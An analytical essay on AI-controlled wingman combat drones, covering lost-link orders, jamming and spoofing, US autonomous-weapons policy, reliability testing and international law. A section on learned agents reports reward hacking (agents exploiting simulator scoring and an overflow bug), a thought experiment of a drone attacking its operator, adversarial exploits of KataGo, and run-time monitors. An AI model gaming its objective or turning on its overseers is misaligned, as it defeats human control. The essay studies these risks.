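Mountains and the curve of the Earth also block these signals. Two aircraft at 10,000 metres can in principle reach each other across about 820 kilometres, but two at 300 metres can reach each other across only about 140, and less over hills. In a steep turn, the drone's wing or body may block the signal. The link can also fail because battle damage has destroyed an antenna or the enemy has shot down the fighter.

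Sometimes the pilot stops transmitting on purpose because an enemy can locate a radio by its signals. The drone can't distinguish this from jamming or the pilot's death unless the pilot has told it to expect, say, three minutes of silence.

Designers must also decide how long a gap counts as a lost link. If the limit is two seconds, an interruption during a hard turn could end the drone's mission. If it is 30 seconds, a drone flying at 300 metres per second covers 9 kilometres while following its last orders.

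### Late and partial messages

A drone can easily detect that its link has gone silent, but a late message can look valid. If two sides are closing at 600 metres per second, an attack order delayed by 20 seconds arrives when they are 12 kilometres closer than when the pilot sent it. Every order should therefore include the time it was sent and the time it expires. A late cancellation is harder to deal with because the drone may already have fired its missile.

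Radios can detect and reject garbled messages, so the more likely problem is that the drone receives one message but not the next. It might receive an order to attack a group of aircraft but miss the correction, five seconds later, that one of them is friendly. Numbering the messages would let the drone detect that one was missing, but not recover its contents.

Acknowledgements don't fully solve the problem of lost messages. If a pilot cancels an attack and gets no reply, either the cancellation or the reply may have been lost. If the pilot confirms receiving a reply, that confirmation can be lost too. Computer scientists call this the two generals' problem, and they have proved that no exchange of messages over an unreliable link can make both sides certain that they agree.

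Designers have to choose what happens to an attack order when messages between the fighter and the drone are lost. The order could stay in force until the pilot cancels it, or it could lapse unless the fighter's computer renews it every few seconds. Letting it lapse is safer, but an enemy could then stop any attack by jamming the link for a few seconds.

### Directional links and relays

A directional antenna sends and receives mainly along a narrow beam. If it is 100 times more sensitive toward the pilot than toward the jammer, it can compensate for a jammer ten times closer than the pilot. The narrow beam is also harder for an enemy to detect.

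However, each aircraft has to know where the other is and keep its beam pointed there while both manoeuvre. If a hard turn breaks the connection, they have to find each other again. The antenna also gives little protection against a jammer in nearly the same direction as the pilot.

Relays pass messages around mountains and over the horizon, but every hop has to work. If each of two hops works 95% of the time, independently of the other, the whole route works about 90% of the time. With two such routes, at least one would work about 99% of the time if they failed independently, but a jammer close to the drone could block both because they end at the same aircraft. Relays also add delay, and an enemy can shoot them down.

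### Five possible standing orders

Better radios make failures rarer, but a drone still needs instructions for them before it takes off. The table compares five.

| Standing order | Military cost | Risk of an unintended engagement | What an enemy gains by jamming |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hold fire and go home | The formation loses the drone's missiles and sensors | Almost none from the drone's weapons | Removes a drone without firing at it |
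| Carry on without weapons | The missiles go unused, but the drone can still search and draw fire | Almost none from the drone's weapons | Disarms the drone while the jamming lasts |
| Finish an approved attack only | The drone can't attack anything new | Low if the approval is recent and the drone has kept track of the targets | Prevents new attacks but not those already approved |
| Fire within preset limits of time, area and target | Small while the enemy stays within the limits | Depends on who else could enter the area | Can't disarm the drone, but makes its identifications worse |
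| Act freely | Smallest, until the drone makes a serious mistake | Highest | A chance to make the drone attack the wrong aircraft |

A drone that flies home could be fired on by its own side, because a silent aircraft approaching friendly forces can look like an attacker. In 2024, the crew of the USS Gettysburg fired on two returning US fighters. The drone would need a return route known to friendly air defences but not to the enemy.

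A drone that continues its mission without using its weapons may still influence the fight, because the enemy can't tell that it won't fire. Enemy pilots may keep their distance or use up missiles on it. This effect will weaken once they notice that jammed drones never shoot.

Some weapons can already finish attacks without a data link. According to Just Security, early versions of the American Switchblade 600, a small drone that dives onto its target, could keep pursuing a selected target after losing their connection. In Operation Spiderweb, Ukraine's attack on Russian airfields in June 2025, operators picked the final groups of targets on their screens, and the drones could then adjust their course and prioritise targets even without a signal. Those targets were parked aircraft, which are much easier to track than aircraft in flight.

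Preset limits amount to approval in advance, as in the named-area arrangement, so the commander has to know who could enter the area before the order expires. An airliner flying at 250 metres per second could reach the area's edge from 7.5 kilometres away during a 30-second order, and from 150 kilometres away during a ten-minute order. The commander needs to know about traffic within that distance.

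The case for preset limits is strongest in a large attack over empty ocean, where heavy jamming would otherwise leave most of the drones unable to fire. The main objection is that the link carries friendly fighters' positions and controllers' warnings as well as orders, so a jammed drone would choose targets with less evidence than usual. US policy would also count the drone as an autonomous weapon, because it would select the targets.

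Reports of weapons acting without operator control come from ground wars and are uncertain. Just Security cites a 2021 United Nations report that Turkish Kargu-2 drones in Libya attacked convoys and retreating fighters without a data connection to their operators. Some analysts concluded that the drones were fully autonomous, which the manufacturer disputes. Ukrainian intelligence says Russia's V2U drone can choose its own targets where radio control is impossible.

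If a drone had orders to act freely once it lost its link to the pilot, an enemy could try to provoke the kind of accident that Senator Gallego feared by jamming the link when allied jets were nearby.

Commanders can give different orders for different situations. On a peacetime patrol, a drone that loses its link should go home, since nobody needs it to shoot. In war, the best default is for the drone to finish only approved attacks, then carry on without using its weapons. Commanders should let it attack within preset limits only as an exception for particular battles, for a short time and in an area they know to be free of friendly and civilian aircraft.

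### An approved attack, 40 seconds later

A variation on the earlier missile-shot example tests these orders. The drone starts tracking a flight of four enemy fighters at 100 kilometres and plans to fire at 60. After 20 seconds, the pilot judges the flight hostile and orders an attack, and the link drops immediately. Forty seconds later, the two sides are 64 kilometres apart and the drone is about seven seconds from launch. At that moment, either the enemy flight turns for home or a fifth aircraft joins it.

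| Standing order | The flight turns for home | A fifth aircraft joins |
|---|---|---|
| Hold fire and go home | No shot | No shot |
| Carry on without weapons | No shot; the drone may follow and watch | No shot; the drone may watch all five |
| Finish an approved attack only | Depends on why the pilot approved it | May attack the original four if it can separate them from the newcomer |
| Fire within preset limits | May attack while they remain in the area | May attack all five if the newcomer appears to match the order |
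| Act freely | Drone decides | Drone decides |

If the pilot approved the attack only because the flight was threatening someone, that reason may no longer hold once the flight turns away. But if the flight belongs to a force that commanders have declared hostile, its aircraft may remain targets while they retreat. The drone can measure the turn but can't work out why the pilot approved the attack, so the order should include an instruction such as "stop if they turn away".

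Following that instruction would usually sacrifice little, because a missile fired from 60 kilometres might well fail to catch a target that was already fleeing. An enemy who guessed the rule could spoil the drone's shot by jamming the link, turning away briefly and coming back, but would lose time and position by doing so.

The fifth aircraft is a harder problem because it could be another enemy, a passing airliner or a friendly fighter chasing the flight, and the pilot has not approved an attack on it. Suppose the drone's radar has a 3-degree beam. At 64 kilometres the beam is more than 3 kilometres across, so two aircraft flying side by side within it may appear as one. The missile's smaller radar might have a 10-degree beam, which would be about 2.6 kilometres across at the target if the missile switched it on 15 kilometres away.

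If the newcomer flies within a few kilometres of the original four, the drone can't be confident which aircraft its missile will hit, and it should hold fire. If the newcomer stays 20 kilometres away and the drone has tracked the four without a break, the attack can reasonably go ahead. The approval should lapse if the drone loses track of the targets or another aircraft comes too close to them, but not just because it is 40 seconds old. Software can check both conditions without a link.

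### The Russian S-70

A standing order works only if the drone still follows it. On 5 October 2024, video from eastern Ukraine showed a jet firing at another aircraft, which fell near Kostiantynivka, a town then under Ukrainian control. The wreckage came from an S-70 Okhotnik, a heavy drone that Russia had tested with its Su-57 fighter, and the jet that shot it down was almost certainly Russian too.

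The most common explanation is that the S-70's operators lost control of it, and the fighter destroyed it to prevent Ukraine from capturing it intact. Russia has not confirmed this. The fighter may have been an Su-57, but its type can't be confirmed from the video. It is also unclear whether the link failed, the drone's software failed or Ukrainian jamming contributed.

If the usual account is right, the drone either had no working lost-link procedure or failed to follow it, and the last safeguard was a crewed fighter close enough to shoot it down. Air forces can't rely on that safeguard for wingman drones, which may be far ahead of their fighters. Destroying the drone also would not stop a missile it had already fired.

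### False commands

An enemy might also try to send the drone false orders. Encryption and digital signatures let the drone reject messages from unknown senders, and time stamps let it reject genuine orders that an enemy has recorded and sent again later. These protections are weaker if the enemy has captured a radio with valid keys or broken into a computer that the drone trusts.

A drone could require stronger proof that an order is genuine when the order is to attack than when it is to stop. A forged order to stop would then be easier to send, but it would prevent a valid attack rather than cause a wrong one. False navigation signals particularly threaten preset limits, because the drone could leave its approved area while its computer still calculates that it is inside.

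Successful hijackings are hard to verify. Iran claimed it took control of an American RQ-170 surveillance drone in 2011, while American officials said the drone had malfunctioned.

### What US policy said in 2012, and what it says now

The 2012 version of Department of Defense Directive 3000.09 required designers of semi-autonomous weapons on uncrewed platforms to plan for "degraded or lost communications". In that situation, the weapon could not choose and attack targets unless they had been "previously selected by an authorized human operator".

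Under that rule, a drone could finish an approved attack, but it could not fire within preset limits or act freely unless senior officials approved the weapon as an exception. The rule also covered "degraded" communications, so it applied when the link still worked, but badly.

The Department of Defense left this clause out of the 2023 version. A drone intended to choose its own targets after losing its link is an autonomous weapon and would still normally need senior review, so the practical difference is smaller than it seems. But the 2012 text explicitly required engineers to prevent a semi-autonomous drone from choosing its own targets after losing its link, even by accident. The 2023 text covers accidents only through general requirements for testing and reliability.

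The Pentagon's 2023 directive on autonomous weapons made one of its general requirements stricter. Under the 2012 version, a weapon that could not complete its attack in the intended time had to stop or "seek" more input from its operator before continuing. The 2023 version requires it to stop or "obtain" that input. A jammed drone can seek input without getting it, so on a literal reading it now has to stop. The new version also limits attacks by area. Scharre, who led the group that drafted the 2012 directive, concludes in *DoD Autonomous Weapons Policy* (2023) that the Pentagon can't field autonomous weapons that are unbounded in time and geography.

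Other changes loosened the policy. The 2023 text lists jamming and degraded communications among the causes of failure that designers must guard against, but adds that guarding against failure does not mean "never engaging targets". It therefore doesn't require a drone to hold fire whenever its link fails. Scharre also points out that the old exemption for defensive weapons applied only where people were present and could shut the weapon down by hand. The 2023 version extends the exemption to weapons on uncrewed vehicles, where the data link may be the only way to shut the weapon down.

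Officials have not publicly explained why they dropped the lost-link clause. Breaking Defense reported that Michael Horowitz, then the Pentagon's director of emerging capabilities policy, called the revision "not a major policy change", described "relatively minor clarifications and refinements", and attributed the timing to a rule that the department must reissue, update or cancel its directives every ten years. Scharre does not mention the clause in his commentary on the most significant changes.

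The 2012 text also required weapons to be robust against "loss of control of the system to unauthorized parties", but the 2023 version removed those words. According to Human Rights Watch (2023), an unnamed official explained the deletion to campaigners by saying that the word "control" had raised questions about how it differed from "judgment". Human Rights Watch objects that "control" usefully covers both the mental decision and the physical act. The protection largely survives, though, because the directive still requires safeguards against "unauthorized parties interfering with the operation of the system".

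The drafters may have thought the lost-link clause was redundant too, because the definition of a semi-autonomous weapon already leaves target selection to an operator. If so, the Pentagon could restore the clause in the revision that Trump ordered in June 2026 with little loss of military capability. Drones could still finish approved attacks, and engineers would again have a plain instruction about what the software must not do when the link fails.

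## How can anyone show that the software is reliable enough?

Testers can collect good evidence that a wingman drone flies safely and follows its orders. They will find it much harder to show that the drone will almost never attack the wrong aircraft, because the acceptable error rate is so low that no affordable number of test flights could confirm it. Simulators can supply the additional trials, but only if they resemble real combat closely enough, and an enemy will look for situations they leave out.

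### Three things to show

Safe flight, which depends on flight autonomy, is the easiest to test because failures are usually obvious and every minute in the air adds some evidence.

Testing whether the drone follows orders takes more effort. Engineers know how it should respond to each order. They can therefore send its computer the same order thousands of times on the ground, with delays, missing messages and late cancellations, and count the wrong responses. Before each of its drones' two missile shots, the Air Force checked that the drones carried out operators' commands.

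A drone can fly perfectly and follow every order but still kill a friendly crew if their aircraft's track is mislabeled as hostile. Testing for that mistake requires targets that the drone should not attack, and the published flight tests have included few or none. Stassis (2026) reports in *YFQ-42A Vengeance becomes first CCA to fire air-to-air munition from internal weapons* that the YFQ-42A fired its missile in secluded airspace. That was the right safety precaution, but it meant that no airliner or friendly fighter was present for the software to confuse with an enemy.

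### The crash of a YFQ-42A

On 6 April 2026 a YFQ-42A crashed shortly after take-off in the California desert. Nobody was hurt, but the aircraft was a total loss. According to General Atomics' *YFQ-42A Returns to Flight Testing* (2026), a safety review traced the crash to an autopilot that had miscalculated the aircraft's weight and centre of gravity. Engineers changed the software, technical authorities approved the changes after a joint review with the Air Force, and the company announced on 21 May that flights had resumed. In Aviation Week's *General Atomics President Explains Autopilot Fault In YFQ-42 Mishap*, the company's president said the fault came from a new, high-performance autopilot developed for the prototype.

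An autopilot uses these figures to work out how far to move the control surfaces. If the aircraft balances further back than the figures indicate, the same movement will pitch the nose more sharply. The YFQ-42A had been flying since August 2025, so months of successful flights had not revealed the problem. General Atomics does not explain how the wrong figures arose or why ground tests missed them. An explanation would be useful because a drone's weight and balance also change when it burns fuel or releases a missile.

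Colonel Helfrich argued in Breaking Defense's *General Atomics CCA drone returns to flight* that the response to the crash "validates our approach to accept acquisition/test risk instead of operational risk". That approach makes good sense for flight autonomy, because the program lost one prototype but found a fault that might otherwise have appeared in a squadron. It works less well for target identification, because a test can't reveal a tendency to attack the wrong targets unless it includes some.

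### How many clean trials are enough?

Suppose a drone completes *n* independent trials without a failure. If its true failure rate is *p*, the chance of such a clean record is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. Testers can work out the highest failure rate that would still give the drone a 5% chance of a clean record:

- (1 − *p*)ⁿ = 0.05
- *p* = 1 − 0.05^(1/*n*) ≈ 3 ÷ *n*

If the software completes *n* independent trials without a failure, the 95% upper bound on its failure rate is about 3 ÷ *n*, an approximation statisticians call the "rule of three". The true rate may be far lower, but the trials alone don't show that.

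| Trials without a failure | The failure rate could still be as high as | For comparison |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 45% | The number of missiles that wingman drones fired in the four published tests |
| 27 | 10.5% | The X-62A's intercepts in April 2026, if none failed |
| 300 | 1% | |
| 3,000 | 0.1%, or 1 in 1,000 | |
| 60,000 | 1 in 20,000 | Roughly how often Patriot crews attacked friendly aircraft in 2003, per coalition sortie |
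| 300,000 | 1 in 100,000 | The mislabelling rate needed in the earlier example of busy peacetime airspace |

At the X-62A's pace of 27 intercepts in eight flights, 3,000 trials would take nearly 900 flights, and 300,000 would take nearly 90,000.

If a drone fails once during testing, testers need about 4,700 trials instead of 3,000 to show that its failure rate is below 1 in 1,000. Even a drone that fails on average once in 2,000 trials, half the allowed rate, has only a 22% chance of completing 3,000 trials without a failure.

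Strictly, the count should start again at zero after developers fix a fault, because the corrected software is a new version and the fix may have introduced another fault. Developers are tempted to leave the failure out of the count instead.

### Rare mistakes, varied conditions and an enemy

The rule of three assumes that trials are independent and resemble future missions. Three thousand repetitions of the same head-on approach in clear weather would give little information about how a jammed drone would respond to an airliner crossing its path at dusk.

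The number of combinations grows quickly. Ten types of aircraft, six viewing angles, and three levels each of weather, nearby traffic, jamming and transponder condition make 10 × 6 × 3 × 3 × 3 × 3 = 4,860 situations, so 3,000 trials would be too few to cover each one even once.

Testers can choose their trials more carefully. The *FY 2025 Annual Report* (2026) from DOT&E, the Pentagon's office for operational testing (testing weapons in realistic conditions), recommends "design of experiments", a set of statistical methods for getting the most information from few tests. In this example, about 60 well-chosen trials could pair every aircraft type with every viewing angle, every type with every level of jamming, and so on. This would be good for finding faults that involve two conditions, but it would miss many that need three or four at once. Even if all 60 trials succeeded, the true failure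 rate could still be about 5%.

An enemy makes the problem worse by looking for the rare situations in which the software fails and then creating them. Suppose one mixture of jamming and flight path makes the software label a friendly aircraft "hostile", and occurs by chance in 1 of every 10,000 encounters. A test of 3,000 random encounters would have a 74% chance of missing it. If an enemy discovered this mixture and could create it in one encounter out of ten, the failure rate would rise a thousandfold without any change to the drone.

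A figure such as "one failure in 1,000" depends on the test conditions as well as the drone. Testers should also give the software to a separate team, with the time and freedom to make it fail, and report that team's findings alongside the statistics.

### What simulation can and can't settle

DOT&E states that live operational testing across all combat scenarios "is simply not feasible". The limits of test ranges are one reason. According to DOT&E's *Test and Evaluation Resources*, modern weapons need more airspace than the ranges have, and too few aircraft can imitate an advanced enemy fighter with a modern radar and jammer. The office wants the Pentagon to build a credible "synthetic range" where an autonomous system's real hardware and software could run through simulated missions.

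A simulator can easily run tests on the scale of Dantas and colleagues' 10 million launches. If a drone's software completed 10 million simulated encounters without attacking the wrong target, the upper bound on its failure rate would be 3 in 10 million, but that bound would apply only inside the simulator.

Suppose the simulator misrepresents 1% of real encounters. In the worst case, the drone fails in all of those encounters, and its real failure rate is at least 1% however many simulated encounters it passes. To show that the simulator misrepresents fewer than 1% of encounters, testers would have to compare it with about 300 real ones and find no important difference. For 0.1%, they would need about 3,000. So in the worst case, testers need as many real trials as they would without the simulator.

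The worst case is unlikely, because some simulator errors, such as the wrong colour for a cloud, don't affect anything that matters. But the details that matter here are the hardest to model. DOT&E warns that rival powers are developing weapons faster than the Pentagon can build validated, detailed models of them. Recent naval electronic-warfare programmes had only two threat models that the intelligence agencies had validated. In the 2025 fiscal year, DOT&E rejected one test plan and one overall test strategy because the programmes lacked the resources to validate their simulations.

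Simulators are more useful for finding failures than for proving there are none. A search program can vary millions of simulated encounters and keep those in which the software came closest to a mistake. Testers can then repeat the worst of these with real aircraft. If the drone behaves as the simulator predicted in these difficult cases, testers have more reason to trust the simulator in easier ones.

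### Written rules and learned behaviour

Aerospace America reports that Major McMullen's test team in Florida has flown XQ-58 drones in intercepts beyond visual range with two kinds of software. One kind follows rules that programmers wrote, called "scripted heuristics", and the other uses agents trained with deep reinforcement learning.

If a written rule forbids a launch beyond 60 kilometres, a tester can read the rule and test the software at 59.9 and 60.1. A learned agent stores its behaviour in a huge set of numbers, none of which corresponds to a rule. It might act sensibly at 59 and 61 kilometres but badly at 60 when the target is turning left. Testers can't find that fault by reading the program, so they have to sample the agent's behaviour and hope the samples are close enough together to catch it. Retraining the agent to fix one mistake may also change its behaviour in situations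 it used to handle well.

The Patriot computer that misclassified a British Tornado as a missile in 2003 applied written criteria that were too broad, but investigators could find those criteria and explain the mistake. After a flight with a learned agent, testers may know what it did but not why. McMullen argued that building trust will require some way to question AI agents after a mission, as instructors question pilots.

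Software does have one advantage over a pilot in a debrief, because testers can rerun the same minute of flight many times. They can make small changes to the recorded sensor data and see which ones reverse the software's decision.

### Agents that learn the wrong lesson

Reinforcement learning can reward tactics that work only because of a simulator's simplifications. *Hierarchical Reinforcement Learning for Air-to-Air Combat*, a 2021 paper by engineers from Lockheed Martin, describes the simulator used in the AlphaDogfight Trials of 2020, where the company's program came second. A program scored damage whenever it held its aircraft's nose within about one degree of an opponent 500 to 3,000 feet away, and the simulator did not model bullets. This favoured the winning program's head-on attacks, because a real gun would have only a fraction of a second to hit an approaching aircraft.

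An older experiment gives a purer example of a program that exploited a software flaw. In the late 1990s the Swedish computer scientist Robert Feldt used simulated evolution to produce programs that would brake a landing aircraft with a cable. Some of the programs applied a force too large for the simulator to store, so it recorded the force as zero and gave them perfect scores. In a real landing, that force would have destroyed the aircraft.

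A better-known story comes from Tucker Hamilton, an Air Force colonel, who in 2023 described a simulated drone that attacked its operator because the operator kept refusing permission to destroy targets. He later explained that he had misspoken and that this was a thought experiment no one had run, so the story is not evidence about the software's reliability.

There is less public evidence on how air-combat agents cope with unfamiliar opponents. In the last AlphaDogfight bout, the human pilot changed his tactics and survived longer, although he still lost, but one fight doesn't prove much. The best evidence comes from the board game Go. Tony Wang, Adam Gleave and colleagues trained a program to look for weaknesses in KataGo, which plays better than any human. In 2023 they reported that their program, which human amateurs could easily beat, won more than 97% of its games against KataGo. KataGo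 had played millions of games against itself without meeting that strange style of play. In a 2024 follow-up study, the researchers tried three defences, and newly trained attackers defeated all of them.

Air combat differs from Go, and an enemy would rarely get to practise against an exact copy of a drone's software, although one that recovered a crashed drone might. The Go result shows that an agent with a superb record can still have a weakness that a much poorer player can exploit, which undermines the argument for trusting an agent because it has beaten every opponent so far.

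### Run-time monitors

Engineers can add a run-time monitor, a separate, simpler program that checks each command from the mission software before the aircraft carries it out and blocks any that would break a fixed limit. The F-16's automatic ground-collision system does something similar for human pilots. It predicts the aircraft's path, takes over if the aircraft is about to hit the ground, and returns control after pulling up. It has saved more than ten pilots.

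One example is a monitor that enforces a geofence, a boundary that the drone must not cross. If a drone flies straight towards the boundary at 300 metres per second and can turn at 4 *g*, or four times the force of gravity, its turning radius is about 2.4 kilometres. A monitor that takes one second to react must therefore start to react at least 2.7 kilometres from the boundary. The calculation uses only position, speed and turning ability, so engineers can check it thoroughly and perhaps prove mathematically that it works whenever those inputs are right.

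A monitor also reduces the testing needed. Suppose the mission software commands the drone to cross the boundary once in 1,000 flights, and the monitor fails to block one such command in 1,000. If the two fail independently, the drone crosses once in a million flights. Testers would need about 3 million clean flights to show that directly, but only about 3,000 trials of each part. They can test the monitor by feeding it bad commands.

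The monitor must not depend on the same faulty information as the software it checks. If the monitor had used the incorrect weight and balance figures that the YFQ-42A's autopilot used, it might have calculated the wrong recovery.

A monitor works for collision avoidance, as it does for geofences, because the limit is a distance that sensors can measure. Identification has no equivalent measurement. To block every attack on friendly aircraft, the monitor would have to know which aircraft are friendly, and if a simple program could do that reliably, it would replace the complicated one.

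Monitors can still prevent some identification mistakes. A monitor could block any missile release made without a current order from an operator, against a track that has sent a valid friendly reply, inside a protected air corridor, or while the drone's identification equipment is failing its self-test. These rules would have caught some errors in past shoot-downs, but none would protect a friendly aircraft that sent no reply and that the operator had also misidentified. The safety rules that engineers tested on the X-62A in HAVE HOLIDAYS are a promising start, but a monitor can remove only some causes of wrong-target attacks.

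### What the Pentagon's directive requires

Section 3 of Directive 3000.09 sets the Department of Defense's testing rules for autonomous and semi-autonomous weapons. The rules apply however the department buys the weapon, so fast-track programmes are not exempt. Testers must try the weapon in realistic conditions against adversaries who adapt, and must analyse "unanticipated emergent behavior", meaning things the system does that nobody designed. They must also test its resistance to cyberattack and confirm that engineers can quickly reprogram its algorithms with new data.

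The rules aim for "sufficient confidence" that the weapon will work as expected but give no failure rate or number of trials. The under secretary for research and engineering is responsible for overseeing minimum thresholds of risk and reliability. Testers need a figure for each weapon and type of mission, because a mistake near an air route has different consequences from one over an empty ocean. Without that figure, they can't say whether 300 trials without a failure are enough.

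Any change made after initial operational testing must go through "appropriate" tests to ensure that it has not weakened critical safety features, with automated tools and simulation where feasible. Testers must look for new "operating states", such as patrolling, tracking or attacking. If DOT&E so directs, each new or revised state gets its own tests, and a change in how the system moves between states may require new operational testing of the whole system.

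This scheme fits written software better than learned software. If an update let a drone go directly from patrolling to attacking without waiting for approval, the list of permitted changes between states would reveal it. But if engineers retrain the software that labels tracks, the drone may label different aircraft "hostile" while still patrolling, tracking and attacking in the same order. The general duty to retest would apply, but on a narrow reading the heavier tests might not. DOT&E should therefore treat any change to target identification as a change to a critical safety feature.

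### Frequent updates and interchangeable software

The Air Force wants to change this software often. In a U.S. Air Force announcement, Helfrich said that the common software standard, A-GRA, would let the service rapidly deploy "the best algorithms" on any compliant aircraft, whoever supplied them, and another official spoke of improving tactics across the fleet fast enough to stay ahead of the threat.

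In February 2026, Anduril demonstrated switching a Fury from one company's mission software to another's during a flight. Tyler Gavin, an Anduril chief engineer, told Aerospace America that flight autonomy first took the aircraft to its test area. Shield AI's Hivemind then took control and carried out a series of test cards, which are short lists of tasks for a flight. Anduril's own mission software then took over and ran the same cards before the aircraft landed.

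The switch is good evidence that the common interface works. Switching could also help testers compare two programs on the same aircraft on the same day. The switch does not show that either program is reliable, and Gavin did not report how well each one performed the tasks.

Interchangeable software multiplies the combinations to test. The Air Force plans to choose one main supplier for the first batch. If that supplier updated its software every three months for two types of aircraft, there would be eight versions a year, and testing each one 3,000 times would take 24,000 trials. Six suppliers would make 12 combinations of software and aircraft and require 144,000 trials a year, though the Air Force won't fly nearly that many combinations.

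After each update, testers can run the old and new versions on the same recorded encounters rather than start testing from nothing. If the two versions disagree in 40 cases out of 100,000, people can examine those 40. If they never disagree, the rate of changed decisions is probably below 3 in 100,000 for encounters like the recorded ones. This comparison catches accidental damage efficiently, but it doesn't help with situations missing from the recordings, including whatever new enemy tactic prompted the update.

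Crewed fighters could collect those recordings without risk to anyone by running the identification software during ordinary flights, unconnected to any weapon, and logging the label it would have given each track. If 100 fighters each flew 200 times a year and tracked 15 other aircraft per flight, they would record 300,000 tracks. Analysts could later identify most of these aircraft from transponder records and friendly position reports. Many would be the same airliners on the same routes, so the tracks would not be fully independent, and no enemy would be trying to fool the software. The Air Force would still learn far more about false "hostile" labels than it can from missile shots in empty airspace.

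Some parts of the programme can safely accept less testing than others. Colonel Alec Spencer, whose office clears weapons to fly on Air Force aircraft, told Aerospace America's conference audience that when the need is urgent he would accept an "80% solution" rather than insist on 99.9%. His engineers would describe the remaining risk and he would take it on. He was talking about whether a weapon can fly on an aircraft and separate from it. Engineers have decades of similar cases to draw on for that question, but no comparable history for software that identifies targets.

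### Who checks the testing

*Weapon Systems Testing* (2025), a report by Congress's investigators at GAO, found that the Pentagon's policies for the programmes that account for most weapons spending largely left out the testing practices of leading companies. Those companies involve testers early, test repeatedly during design, use detailed digital copies of the product and keep asking users for their views. GAO made 13 recommendations. The Pentagon agreed with seven, partly agreed with five and rejected one.

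GAO complains partly that testing comes too late, when the problems it reveals are already expensive to fix. The wingman programme looks better than most on this point. MeriTalk's *Air Force Tests Collaborative Combat Aircraft in Operational Exercise* describes a multi-day exercise in Nevada where the Air Force tried out the drones in realistic operations, along with a faster process for operational testing. Letting future users find problems early is close to what GAO recommends, provided the faster process still produces enough data.

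GAO's *Weapon Systems Annual Assessment* (2026) found that few programmes test a complete digital prototype in a simulated operational environment. It also found that 18 of the 40 programmes that entered one of the Pentagon's fast-track routes between 2018 and 2025 did so with immature technology. The assessment has no separate entry for the CCA, so these findings describe Pentagon weapons buying in general rather than the drones.

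DOT&E's latest annual report has no CCA chapter either, which is unsurprising because it covers the year to September 2025 and the first CCA flew only that August. Its general results are not encouraging. Of 26 evaluations, the office judged the testing adequate in 16, partly adequate in six and inadequate in four. The shortcomings included too little data, poor simulations and test versions that differed from the ones units received. The office could judge the combat effectiveness of 11 weapons and found four (36%) fully effective, compared with 53% over the previous nine years. With so few weapons, the drop could be due to chance.

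The MQ-25, an uncrewed carrier-based tanker with no attack role, shows how testing can fall behind a production schedule. The Navy had planned a production decision for 2025, but DOT&E found too little data to inform it because the Navy had not completed adequate operational assessments with representative aircraft and ground equipment. The Air Force ordered production CCAs in June 2026, before either type had fired a missile.

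DOT&E, the office that should judge the evidence, has shrunk. In May 2025 Hegseth ordered it to drop any work that the law did not require and to cut its civilian staff, according to GAO. The order roughly halved the office, which had 94 people. In November he told the department to reduce test oversight and streamline testing requirements. DOT&E now plans to study what expertise the Pentagon's testing workforce has lost, and says it needs people skilled in software and data analysis to measure the risks of AI systems.

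## What does international law require, and who answers for a wrongful shot?

International law doesn't forbid a drone from choosing among targets, but it requires people to make sure that every attack is lawful. A pilot who approves an attack on a flight of enemy fighters therefore has to consider every shot the approval allows, including those the drone will choose later. If the drone shoots down an airliner instead, other governments can hold the state that flew the drone responsible. Convicting any one person would be much harder, because war crimes generally require intent or something close to it, and each person involved may have made only a small mistake.

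### The duties in an air-to-air attack

Additional Protocol I, a 1977 addition to the Geneva Conventions, contains the most detailed rules on attacks in the law of armed conflict, also called international humanitarian law. The United States and Türkiye have not joined the protocol, but customary law, which binds every state, contains many of the same rules. The protocol's rules on attacks are meant mainly to protect civilians on the ground. For combat in the air, it requires each side to take "all reasonable precautions" to avoid civilian losses and otherwise leaves older rules in place.

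Under the principle of distinction, pilots may attack only combatants and military objectives. An object is a military objective if it contributes effectively to the enemy's military action and destroying it would bring a definite military advantage at the time. An enemy fighter on patrol almost always qualifies, but an airliner does so only if the enemy is using it for a military purpose such as carrying troops.

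Proportionality forbids an attack if the civilian harm the attacker expects would be excessive compared with the military advantage. The test is what the attacker could expect beforehand, so a shot can be lawful even if it harms more civilians than expected. As precautions, attackers must also do everything feasible to verify the target, and cancel the attack if it becomes clear that the target is protected. Since they can't reliably recall a missile, they have to do most of this checking before launch.

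Civil aircraft have some extra protection. The Chicago Convention, the main treaty on civil aviation, bars states from using weapons against civil aircraft in flight. Governments agreed to that rule in 1984, the year after a Soviet fighter shot down a Korean airliner with 269 people on board. For wartime, a 2009 manual by experts convened at Harvard advises attackers to presume, when in doubt, that an airliner is not helping the enemy. Under the manual, an airliner doesn't lose its protection just by entering a no-fly zone. The manual isn't binding, but military lawyers use it.

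The protocol also forbids attacking aircrew while they parachute from an aircraft in distress. If they land in enemy-held territory, they must get a chance to surrender before anyone attacks them, unless they are plainly committing a hostile act. These rules do not protect paratroopers.

Finally, states that have joined the protocol must review each new weapon to determine whether its use would break international law. The United States does this under its own policy. It is unclear when a software update changes a wingman drone enough to call for another review. GGE on LAWS's *Rolling text* (2025), a draft by the United Nations group of government experts on lethal autonomous weapons systems (LAWS), recommends reviewing any modification that significantly affects how a weapon identifies, selects or engages targets. That would surely include retraining the software that labels tracks.

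### Who must judge when the drone picks

The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC), which promotes respect for the Geneva Conventions, argues in *Autonomous Weapon Systems and International Humanitarian Law* (2026) that machines can carry out technical tasks, but a person must determine whether an attack is lawful and remains accountable for that decision. In the ICRC's view, an attack with an autonomous weapon begins when a person activates the weapon, because nobody has to intervene after that. The person must therefore assess in advance every strike that might follow, over the whole area and period in which the weapon is active. The ICRC acknowledges that lawyers disagree about when an attack begins, but its position is sensible because any later starting point would leave nobody to make the assessment.

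A pilot who approves a flight of four enemy fighters as targets can manage to judge whether the drone's possible shots are lawful. If the drone fires both of its missiles, it can aim them at two different aircraft, which allows six pairs, or aim both at any one of the four, for a total of ten options. If all four aircraft are lawful targets and nobody else is near them, all ten options are lawful, so the pilot doesn't need to consider each one separately and the drone's choice matters only tactically.

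An order to attack any enemy fighter in an area is much harder to assess in advance, because the pilot or commander has to consider every aircraft that could enter the area before the order expires.

The table shows how the duties would divide when a pilot approves a flight and the drone picks within it.

| Duty | The pilot | Commanders and planners | What the drone can contribute |
|---|---|---|---|
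| Distinction | Judges that all four aircraft are lawful targets | Decide what evidence pilots need | Track the four without a break |
| Proportionality | Considers who is nearby and below | Decide how much risk to civilians the mission justifies | Estimate where wreckage could fall |
| Precautions | Checks the evidence and cancels if it changes | Set limits of time and area, and supply air-traffic data | Hold fire if a newcomer approaches or the order expires |
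| Civil aircraft | Treats doubt as a reason to wait | Mark air routes and warn airlines | Compare tracks with flight plans |
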